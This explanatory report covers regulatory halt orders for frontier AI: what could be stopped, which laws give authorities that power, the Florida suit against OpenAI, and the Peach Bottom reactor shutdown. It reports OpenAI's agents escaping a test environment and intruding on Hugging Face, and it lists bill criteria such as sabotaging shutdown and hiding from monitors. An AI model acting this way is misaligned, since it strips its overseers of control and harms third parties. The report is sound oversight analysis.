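# What a regulatory halt order could practically stop in frontier AI

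## The activities a halt order could target

A halt order is a binding instruction from a public authority or a court to stop a named activity. Regulators issue such orders in many industries. In March 2019, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded two versions of the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order. Something similar happened in AI in June 2026, when the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its Claude models, and the company withdrew both models for all users. Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026 that would let officials halt work at any such company.

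An AI model is harder to halt than an aircraft, which is a single object in one place. The model is a file, and copies of it can sit on a training cluster, behind a product with millions of users, on the company's internal servers and on strangers' hard drives at the same time. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study that covers escalators, railways and AI, attributes the difficulty to the fact that many actors share control of an AI system, and halting it in one place need not halt it in another. It therefore helps to identify the activities an order could target before asking who may issue one.

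### From training run to release

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. In its first and largest stage, pre-training, the software adjusts the weights as it processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The run also uses a large fraction of the company's computing power while it lasts, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).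 Some developers own the machines, while others rent them from a compute provider, a company that supplies chips, data centres or cloud services.

During a training run, engineers periodically save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, so that they can restart from the latest one if the run fails. Checkpoints also mean that a run stopped on a regulator's instruction loses very little progress.

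Pre-training produces a base model that is not yet much use as a product. Developers make it useful through post-training, in which they train it further on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning) or let it produce outputs and reward the good ones (reinforcement learning). Post-training needs much less computing power than pre-training and has no natural end, since developers go on fine-tuning a model after its release. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes a growing part of the capability gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. An order that defines "training" as pre-training alone would therefore miss much of what makes models more capable.

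Inference means running a finished model. It produces every answer in a chat window and every step of an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as code, browsers and accounts. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips because it means running very many copies at once, but one group running one copy needs only that small cluster.

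Developers are usually the first to use a new model, and they can start well before any customer hears of it. Anthropic put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February 2026, after an alignment review, which is a check for signs that a model might act against its developers' intentions. The model's system card, the document in which the company reports its tests, has a separate entry for this review. Partner organisations got access from early April, so for roughly six weeks almost all use of the model, apart from outside testing, took place within the company. An order confined to public release would not have affected that use.

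The next activity is giving the public access to a model, which happens in two main ways. Ordinary users open an app or a website, while businesses connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which passes requests to a model on servers that the customer does not control. In both cases people receive outputs and never the weights. They use a system built around the model, with filters, web access and other components. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that contains it. A developer can also release one model in more than one form. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of a single model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is for a small number of trusted partners.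 An order against Fable 5 would therefore have different effects from an order against the underlying model.

Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and users can then run the model on their own hardware and retrain it as they like. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models total around one terabyte, which fits on a single consumer hard drive. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable the safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

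### Four targets

Researchers who study halts often sort activities by the kind of computation. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), for example, distinguishes the capacity to restrict training, post-training and inference. Sorting activities by who controls the computation is more useful for someone drafting an order. Training and post-training can share a heading because both happen on machines that the developer runs or rents. Inference has to be split up because it happens in three settings: for customers, for the developer's own staff, and on the machines of people who have downloaded the weights.

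| Target | What would physically have to stop | Who controls it | Can the stop be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, including post-training | The computation that updates the weights | The developer, and the compute provider where the developer rents | Yes, by resuming from a checkpoint |
| Public access | The servers' answers to requests from apps and the API | The developer, and any cloud platform that offers the model to its own customers | Yes, by switching the service back on |
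| Internal use | Inference for staff and for the company's own AI agents | The developer | Yes, and just as easily |
| Released weights | Every copy, on every machine that holds one | Whoever has a copy | A publisher can remove its own download page and later restore it; the copies already taken stay in use throughout |

The controls are finer than the table can show. For public access, *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what a hosting platform's operator could do: slow down requests, suspend a particular customer, retire a version of the model, or shut down the platform entirely. Commercial platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI already have some of these controls, though much of what they document is the retirement of old versions, with notice to customers and time to migrate. A regulator that needed an urgent halt would want to have versions retired without the notice period.

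For training, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that developers who rent large amounts of cloud computing keep big runs in specific data centres and set up a direct line to the operator, who could then physically shut down the hardware immediately. Under this arrangement, the developer requests the shutdown. The same line could technically carry a government's shutdown order, but a contract or law would have to provide for that.

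Halting one activity can also affect the others. Barnett worries that if an order stops all training but allows internal use, a model good enough to automate AI research could speed up the invention of better training methods through inference alone, leaving the company further ahead after the halt than before it. Conversely, a ban on all inference inside the company would stop much of its post-training, because reinforcement learning runs the model repeatedly to produce outputs for scoring. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, developers now use AI systems for major parts of their own safety work and oversight, so a blanket halt to internal use might also disable some of the tools that monitor other systems.

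Most of the stops in the table are easy to reverse, which suits an authority that expects to lift its order but is a drawback if the aim is to get rid of a model for good. A regulator could order deletion, but Barnett regards verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many checkpoints, and a company that had erased them all might have no way to prove it. He concludes that governments would do far better to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain it afterwards. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted plans for an international halt. A reader may doubt that models of the kind he fears are close, but his point about copies applies to any model.

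Releasing weights is a different case because the release, rather than the halt, is irreversible. The *Standards Profile* treats publication and a leak alike, since in either case the developer can no longer shut down what other people build with the weights. If a developer has shared the weights with only a limited group, Barnett thinks authorities might still step in to prevent further spread, although verifying that no one had made another copy would be extremely hard.

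### Withholding, revoking and ordering

A government can bring an activity to a stop in three ways, and they place the burden on different people.

A regulator can stop an activity by withholding permission if a rule makes that activity unlawful without approval. In the nuclear industry, for example, a company needs a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes this as approval regulation and considers how it could apply to AI, with developers making a case for safety before development begins. Under such a rule, the activity stays unlawful until the regulator approves it, so the company has to come forward, describe its plans and produce the evidence.

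An authority can revoke a permission it has already given. Somebody then has to wind down an activity that is under way, but the authority at least knows who the operator is, what the operator does and on what conditions. The authority may also be able to let a permission lapse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that carry out very large training runs only with a cryptographic licence from some authority. If the licence expires after a set time, the authority can end the permission by not renewing it.

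A regulator can also order a company to stop an activity that was lawful until the order arrived. The regulator must learn of the activity, find a legal power that covers it, gather enough evidence to justify using that power, and describe what has to stop precisely enough that the company cannot technically comply while continuing essentially the same activity. All of this takes time, and the company has most of the relevant knowledge.

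One 2026 bill contains all three. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require companies to get government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that companies could lose that authorisation, and that a new federal department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or made inoperative. Until the department had its staff and rules in place, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune any system above a computing threshold, initially 10²⁵ operations, or deploy any such system not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill has not left committee. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and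 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

For now, a frontier developer needs no general licence to train or run a model in the United States or the European Union. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), asks agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This limits officials acting under the section, but Congress could still create a licence, which it has not done. State AI laws, in Perez's reading, impose duties to report, assess or disclose. In the EU, the AI Act obliges developers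 of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and manage serious risks, but they do not have to wait for approval.

So a government usually has nothing to withhold or revoke, and it needs a separate power to order a frontier developer to stop. Some pending proposals would create one. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from June 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Those three activities correspond to the first three rows of the table. The overview mentions no power in the bill over weights that other people have already downloaded, and an order to the developer could probably do little about them.

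Agreements between governments and companies can also produce a pause, as when OpenAI delayed a model release in June 2026 at the government's request. Such a pause lasts only as long as the company is willing. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes supervision by contract as a starting point, concedes that a laboratory facing a stop affecting years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work somewhere the contract does not cover.

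### Telling whether a halt worked

Whichever activity a halt order targets, its success depends on whether the activity stopped, for whom, how quickly, and whether anyone outside the company could tell.

A halt can do well on one of these and badly on another. When a company closes its API, customers get error messages within moments and the shutdown is publicly visible, but the company's own engineers may be using the same model an hour later. If the company pauses a pre-training run, the computation stops, but the chips are then free for fine-tuning another model, and whether the activity has stopped depends on how the order defined it. Customers would not notice either way. The *Singapore Consensus* lists among its research priorities an infrastructure that would make outside authorities aware of internal deployments above regulatory thresholds, which suggests that authorities cannot count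 on knowing about them today.

A two-day delay in stopping a three-month training run lets it get only two days further, but the same delay matters much more when an AI agent is in the middle of a break-in. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later, as Perez recounts. During those four days, a regulator with full power to halt OpenAI's internal use of its AI would have had no reason to order OpenAI to stop.

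## Which authorities can order a stop today

An official who learns of a dangerous activity in time still needs a legal power that covers it. In a study published in October 2026, Perez searched forty AI governance instruments for such powers. He included national, regional and international texts written mainly to govern AI systems or services, as well as the technical standards and company safety policies that operate alongside them. He excluded laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that ban a particular kind of output, such as deepfakes. The list does not cover every country, and Perez thinks it probably leaves out some instruments that fit his criteria.

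### Seven binding provisions

Perez counted a provision if it gave a public authority the power to order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required developers to build in the capacity to halt. He excluded measures that cut off one user but leave the system running for everyone else. Seven of the forty instruments have at least one such binding provision: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The proportion means little, because thirteen of the forty are US state laws on a single subject, companion chatbots.

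California's law has the least to do with dangerous models. If a business customer modifies an AI system so that it can no longer attach the required disclosure to its output, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours. The state attorney general can sue to enforce this, but other licensees can keep using the system.

Under the other six, a public authority can order something to stop:

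| Who can order it | Legal basis | What the order can target | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | EU AI Act, Article 93 | A general-purpose model's availability on the EU market | The Commission considers the measure "necessary and appropriate" |
| National market surveillance authorities in the EU | EU AI Act, Articles 79 to 83 | A high-risk system's availability on the market | The system breaches the Act or presents a risk |
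| Head of any Korean central government agency | Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | A service in operation | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Korea's Minister of Science and ICT | Framework Act on AI, Article 40 | An operator's breach of its safety duties | An investigation finds the breach |
| Vietnamese state agencies | Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | A system in operation | A serious incident |
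| Chinese regulators | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023), Article 21 | A generative AI service | The provider refuses to correct a fault, or the circumstances are serious |
| Chinese regulators | Measures on human-like AI services (2026), Article 30 | User registration, or the service | For a complete stop, the provider refuses to correct a fault |

Only two of these powers, one Korean and one Vietnamese, let an official halt a system that is running. The EU AI Act leaves halting running systems to private parties. Makers of high-risk systems (those used in areas such as medicine, hiring and policing) must give the person overseeing the system a "stop" button or similar control, which no public authority may use. A business that uses such a system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. EU legislators have postponed most of the duties on high-risk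 systems to December 2027 or later.

The remaining thirty-three instruments either do not cover halting or have no legal force. Three company policies and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 come closest to a halt order. In them, developers promise to delay or withhold a dangerous model, but not to stop one already running. OpenAI's policy, for example, commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its Critical capability threshold until the company has specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this threshold for cybersecurity. It paused the internal activities that did not meet its stricter security controls, moved the model into isolated test environments, and continued developing it.

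### The European Commission's power over models

Article 93 is the only binding provision in the survey that applies to frontier developers' general-purpose models. The procedure around it has three stages.

A stop order under the EU AI Act usually follows an evaluation by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means.

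The AI Office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission demands anything, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to take measures against that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act.

If the dialogue fails, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Although the Act calls this a "request", a provider that refuses faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez concludes that the request is binding once made.

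Article 93 gives the Commission more freedom than this sequence suggests. The Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but Article 93 sets no such condition for asking it to withdraw a model. The dialogue is also optional. In an emergency, the Commission could therefore arguably demand withdrawal immediately, though a company that challenged a fine for not complying would press the Commission in court to explain why withdrawal was necessary without an evaluation. Article 93 sets no deadline for any stage, so officials could not know in advance whether the usual process would take days or months.

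The power concerns the EU market, so a developer could comply with a withdrawal request by refusing European customers while it continued to train the model and sell it elsewhere. Whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally is a separate question. The Act defines recall of AI systems broadly, to include taking a system out of service or disabling its use once businesses already have it. If the Commission applied the same definition to models, it could require a developer to cut off European firms that had built the model into their products.

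Developers can also commit in advance to withdrawing a model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Under Measure 4.2, a company that has signed the code commits to keeping a model off the market, restricting it, withdrawing it or recalling it if the company cannot determine that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. These risks include people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The company itself judges whether the risks are acceptable, so the commitment helps an official only if the company does not find them acceptable.

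### Korea, Vietnam and China

On paper, Korea has the broadest power over a running service. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. The agency can make this request when harm is imminent, without waiting for an accident or proving that anyone has broken a rule.

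The weakness is that companies don't have to build a shutdown mechanism beforehand. The Minister of Science and ICT may publish emergency shutdown as a recommended safety measure, but cannot make companies adopt it under this law. An agency could therefore ask a company to activate a mechanism that does not exist, and the company would presumably cite that as good cause for refusing. Perez also doubts that the arrangement would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated body supports it.

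Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, did not fix this. The minister must investigate before ordering an operator to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties, and an operator that disobeys faces an administrative fine. The minister could use this power against a company with poor risk management, but it would be of little use against an AI agent in the middle of an intrusion.

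Under Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment when necessary, without having to show that the company has failed to act. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. In the meantime, the state can request that an operator suspend or end one of these systems if it determines that the system risks serious harm, even if no harm has occurred yet.

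The Chinese rules serve mainly to control information. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the cause, for instance by training the model further. Regulators can suspend the service, but normally only after warnings, public criticism and an order to correct the fault within a set period. The 2026 measures, which took effect on 15 July, cover AI services that imitate human interaction. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, and store the records. Perez found no other law in force that specifies what a company must preserve when it stops a system. All these rules apply to the service that the public uses, so the company can keep the underlying model on its servers after the service closes.

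### American law and the proposals to change it

No AI-specific US law gives an official the power to stop a running system. Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to get a license, and it leaves open who could order a halt. It divides AI security tasks among the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of War, the Treasury Secretary, the budget director and the National Cyber Director without naming a lead. Its firmest provision directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution happens after the damage is done. When the government acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls instead.

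California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents but do not give the authorities receiving the reports the power to interrupt a model. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an authority within 24 hours.

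The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would create such a power. It would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at U.S. cloud prices. A company would be covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Personal, academic and non-commercial services would be exempt.

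The revenue test could leave a gap if a court applied it to each model separately. A company could then argue that a model in its first year on sale, or one it had kept for its own staff, had earned nothing the year before. The Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have to update the definitions every year, could close the gap by rule.

Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

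- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the technology down.

The Secretary could order any of these, or other action proportionate to the case, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
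- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by lifting its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires actual harm, so the Secretary could act against a model that had merely hidden something from its monitors. But the event must already have happened, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act on an imminent risk.

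An incident also has to occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberate attempts, in a controlled environment, to make a system misbehave. This exclusion would matter in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, which began while OpenAI was testing its models' cyber capabilities. Government lawyers could argue that the test stopped being controlled when the agents reached the open internet. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still undergoing structured testing. To cover such cases, a drafter would need to exclude only events that stay inside the test environment.

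A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the records of how the system had been running. It would also have to notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. Because the weights must be preserved, the company could not comply by destroying the model. Preserving them keeps evidence for investigators and also makes the model easy to restart.

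The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The request would fail if the Secretary did not decide it within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. For a company at the minimum revenue of $500 million a year, the $20 million fine is nearly fifteen times what it earns from its models in a day. The deterrent weakens as companies grow, and one that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its models takes in more each day than the maximum fine. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court for relief.

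None of the four listed measures mentions training. The Secretary might still order a company to pause a training run as proportionate action, but the company would have grounds to contest the order. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was clearer about training. It defined a "full shutdown" as ending the training of a covered model, the operation of the model, and the operation of all derivatives (modified versions) that the developer controls. The definition excluded copies on other people's machines, since the developer does not control them.

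SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers, and in some circumstances the operators of computing clusters, to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would do so, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The decision to shut down would have begun with the developer. According to Perez, no American proposal before the AI Kill Switch Act would have let a public authority intervene in a running system. That bill was in a House subcommittee when Perez wrote, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

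### Asking a court

A public official without the power to order a halt can ask a court for one under general law. Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that someone had stopped the system in 241 of them. Courts were responsible for 41 of those stops, 28 on public-law grounds and 13 in private disputes. In 2020, for example, an Italian court found that the delivery company Deliveroo had used a discriminatory algorithm to rank its riders and ruled that the company had to change it.

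In a much larger attempt, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court on 28 September 2026 for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, which would last while the court decides the main case. That case began in June with the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which named five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) explains that the state's claims rest on its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, on negligence and on public nuisance. The case spent part of the summer in federal court, until a judge there found no jurisdiction over the consumer-protection claims and sent it back, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026).

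WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists six prohibitions sought in the Florida attorney general's motion. Five concern ChatGPT as a product and cover familiar subjects for consumer law: offering it to minors in Florida, collecting young children's data without notice, misrepresenting its safety, misrepresenting it as human, and drawing out conversations to keep users engaged. The sixth would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval.

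That request goes well beyond what a halt order usually does. It would make development unlawful for one company until somebody approved it, in effect a licensing requirement created by a court without legislation. A judge who granted it would have to decide who counts as independent, what the approval should cover, and whether "developing" a model includes fine-tuning one already on sale. The judge would also have to accept that a law about selling products to Floridians can govern training runs in other states. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* includes no halt to development in its summary of what the June complaint asked for. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, welcomed the suit.

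The motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restraints, including the Hugging Face intrusion, as well as attempts to hack US government websites. It also cites the company's own calls for regulation, arguing that the defendants have "asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models three days earlier and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. It added that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". The injunction would let outsiders, rather than OpenAI, decide when training resumes.

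The court had not ruled on the motion by mid-November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

### Whether officials should have the power

The main evidence for new halt powers comes from Perez's study of incidents. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases. He judged that someone could have used an existing means to stop it in 340 of these, and that in the other 632 a stop was possible but something was missing. The missing element was legal authority in 506 of those cases and technology in 126.

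These figures depend partly on how Perez classified the cases. He treated harms from AI-generated content that spreads on platforms, such as deepfakes, as gaps in the law, but acknowledges that another reader might call many of them technical. The pattern also reverses for autonomous systems. Among the 35 such incidents in which a stop was possible but absent, technology was missing in 30. Only 6 of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots. The study therefore supports giving officials authority over harmful AI in general, but offers little direct evidence about frontier agents. It does suggest that a power to order them stopped would achieve little unless the law also required companies to build the means to carry out the order. The AI Kill Switch Act would do both, while Korea's emergency shutdown illustrates the weakness of a law that provides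 only the power to order a stop.

Another argument is that governments will intervene anyway. Anthropic contested the June directive, arguing among other things that the government had shown no harm, but it accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. A company ordered to stop under such a statute would at least know the grounds and be able to appeal.

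Critics of halt powers can point out that officials would often be acting on the regulated company's own evidence. Developers design the tests and interpret the results, and regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to run their own evaluations, so an official might halt a safe model or miss a dangerous one. A mistaken halt can also do damage, because hospitals, banks and utilities may depend on the model. SB 1047 and the federal AI Kill Switch Act both provide for someone to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure, though the federal bill places this step in the Secretary's rulemaking and does not repeat it in the section on emergency orders. Each additional channel for stop commands also gives attackers another one to imitate, so Perez argues that systems should authenticate a command and verify the sender's authority before carrying it out.

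Careful drafting could deal with much of this. Perez proposes that emergency orders should give reasons, identify the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. Prompt review would limit the harm from a mistaken order.

Drafting does much less to address concerns about competition. According to the Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, the Trump administration favours light regulation because the United States is competing with China, and a December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty state ones. Developers also take competition into account. Anthropic's safety policy sets out three scenarios for competitors' behaviour, and commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in only two of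 them. A company under a halt order no longer has that choice, but a rival in another jurisdiction can carry on.

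## What it takes to halt a reactor or an offshore rig

Officials in older industries have ordered halts for decades, and two American cases show what an order needs to stay in force. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, shut a power station because of how its staff behaved. In 2010 the Interior Department suspended a class of drilling in the Gulf of Mexico after a disaster on one rig, but a court blocked its first attempt.

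### Peach Bottom, 1987

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors, Units 2 and 3, at the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room. On 31 March the agency ordered the company to shut Unit 3 within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Unit 2 was already down for refuelling.

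Nothing had broken and nobody had been hurt. According to initial findings, control room staff had slept or been inattentive at times over at least the previous five months, mainly on the night shift, and managers either knew or should have known. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) adds that operators had sometimes left the control area unattended and played video games. The NRC concluded that it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely (*Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart*, 1988). It also judged continued operation an immediate threat to the public, but it did not have to predict a particular accident. Losing confidence in the company was enough to justify the halt because the company held its licence on the understanding that it could run the plant safely.

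The order took effect as soon as the NRC issued it, and the company could respond only afterwards (Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, 1987). The company's own operators had to carry it out, because nobody else was licensed to run those controls. The NRC was therefore relying on a workforce whose attentiveness it doubted, and it put inspectors in the control room to watch. *Peach Bottom Shift Inspection Watch List* (Cowgill, 1987) sets out a round-the-clock rota from four days before the order to three days after it.

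The shutdown at Peach Bottom was easy to confirm, because a running reactor heats its coolant and sends electricity to the grid. The NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Status Report* (1987) put the coolant in both units at about 150°F (66°C) in September 1987 and recorded that Unit 3 had been in cold shutdown since 1 April. State regulators also made the company log the source and price of the power it bought or generated as a replacement, so they could see what the lost electricity was costing.

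Inspectors were much worse at finding the problem in the first place. In June 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator apparently asleep, but the operator claimed he had been pretending. Although the agency kept inspectors permanently at the site, the wider practice came to light only through the tip. In May 1987 a company lawyer passed on a claim that an operator had twice woken a sleeping NRC inspector (Gutierrez, 1987, *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*). NRC investigators did not substantiate it. They found that the inspector had become very tired and left the room to revive himself. According to the control room's door log, at least one inspector was present all night except for 27 minutes.

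Restarting took far longer than stopping. The NRC required the company to explain what had gone wrong and propose a remedy, then made completion of the approved plan the main condition for restart. The company submitted its first plan in August 1987, but the agency's staff put it aside in October, mainly because it did not deal with the company's failure to find and correct its own problems. The chairman and the president retired in March 1988, and their replacement brought in a new head of nuclear operations. The NRC accepted a revised plan in October 1988 and sent a team to inspect the results in February 1989. It also took comments from the public and the neighbouring states.

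In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3–0 to lift the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. But the NRC's *Modification of Requirements of Order* (1989) only let Unit 2 run at up to 35% of full power, and kept the company under the order until the company had shown in operation that its changes worked. The agency had planned "hold-points", stages of the startup that the company could not pass without new authorisation, with inspectors on site day and night.

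The halt took a week to order, about a day to carry out and more than two years to lift. The company put its shutdown costs for 1987 at $58 million. The Los Angeles Times gave a total of about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement power and the company's share of a $1.25 million fine. The company told state regulators that it would not charge customers for replacement power where the NRC's order was the sole cause of the outage.

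The halt made work for the regulator too. Johnson, Urban and Myers (1989) recorded 465 hours of resident inspection over six weeks in early 1989, at two reactors that were not running. There was plenty to inspect because the order had stopped little besides power production. Crews refitted the control boards and replaced large pipes in Unit 3 during the halt.

Peach Bottom was one of several plants in this position. In July 1988 the NRC listed seven reactors at four sites as shut down and needing its authorisation to operate. The agency did not always act so firmly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* complains that the NRC treated sleeping staff harshly in 1987 and leniently in 2007, for no apparent reason.

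### Decay heat and the safe state

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction in seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain it. The fuel stays hot, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and go on releasing heat as they decay. A standard approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives the size of this decay heat:

P/P₀ ≈ 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

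Here P₀ is the reactor's heat output before shutdown, P is its heat output afterwards, t is the number of seconds since shutdown, and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. The table applies the formula to a reactor that had run for a year at 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat. Such a reactor generates about 1,000 MW of electricity, close to the capacity of one Peach Bottom unit.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full heat output | Heat still to remove |
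|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 180 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 MW |
| 1 month | 0.13% | 4 MW |

Designers use more detailed methods, which give somewhat more heat in the first hours, but the heat still falls quickly at first and then very slowly. Without cooling, even 13 MW will eventually boil away the water that covers the fuel. At Fukushima in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out power to their cooling systems, and three cores melted.

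An order that only told a company to switch off a reactor would therefore be dangerously incomplete. The NRC instead told Philadelphia Electric to put both units in cold shutdown and keep them there. In that state the chain reaction has stopped and the coolant is too cool to boil at atmospheric pressure. The company also had to explain how it would follow the safety rules while the reactors were cold. By early 1988 workers had removed all the fuel from Unit 3, according to an NRC inspection report.

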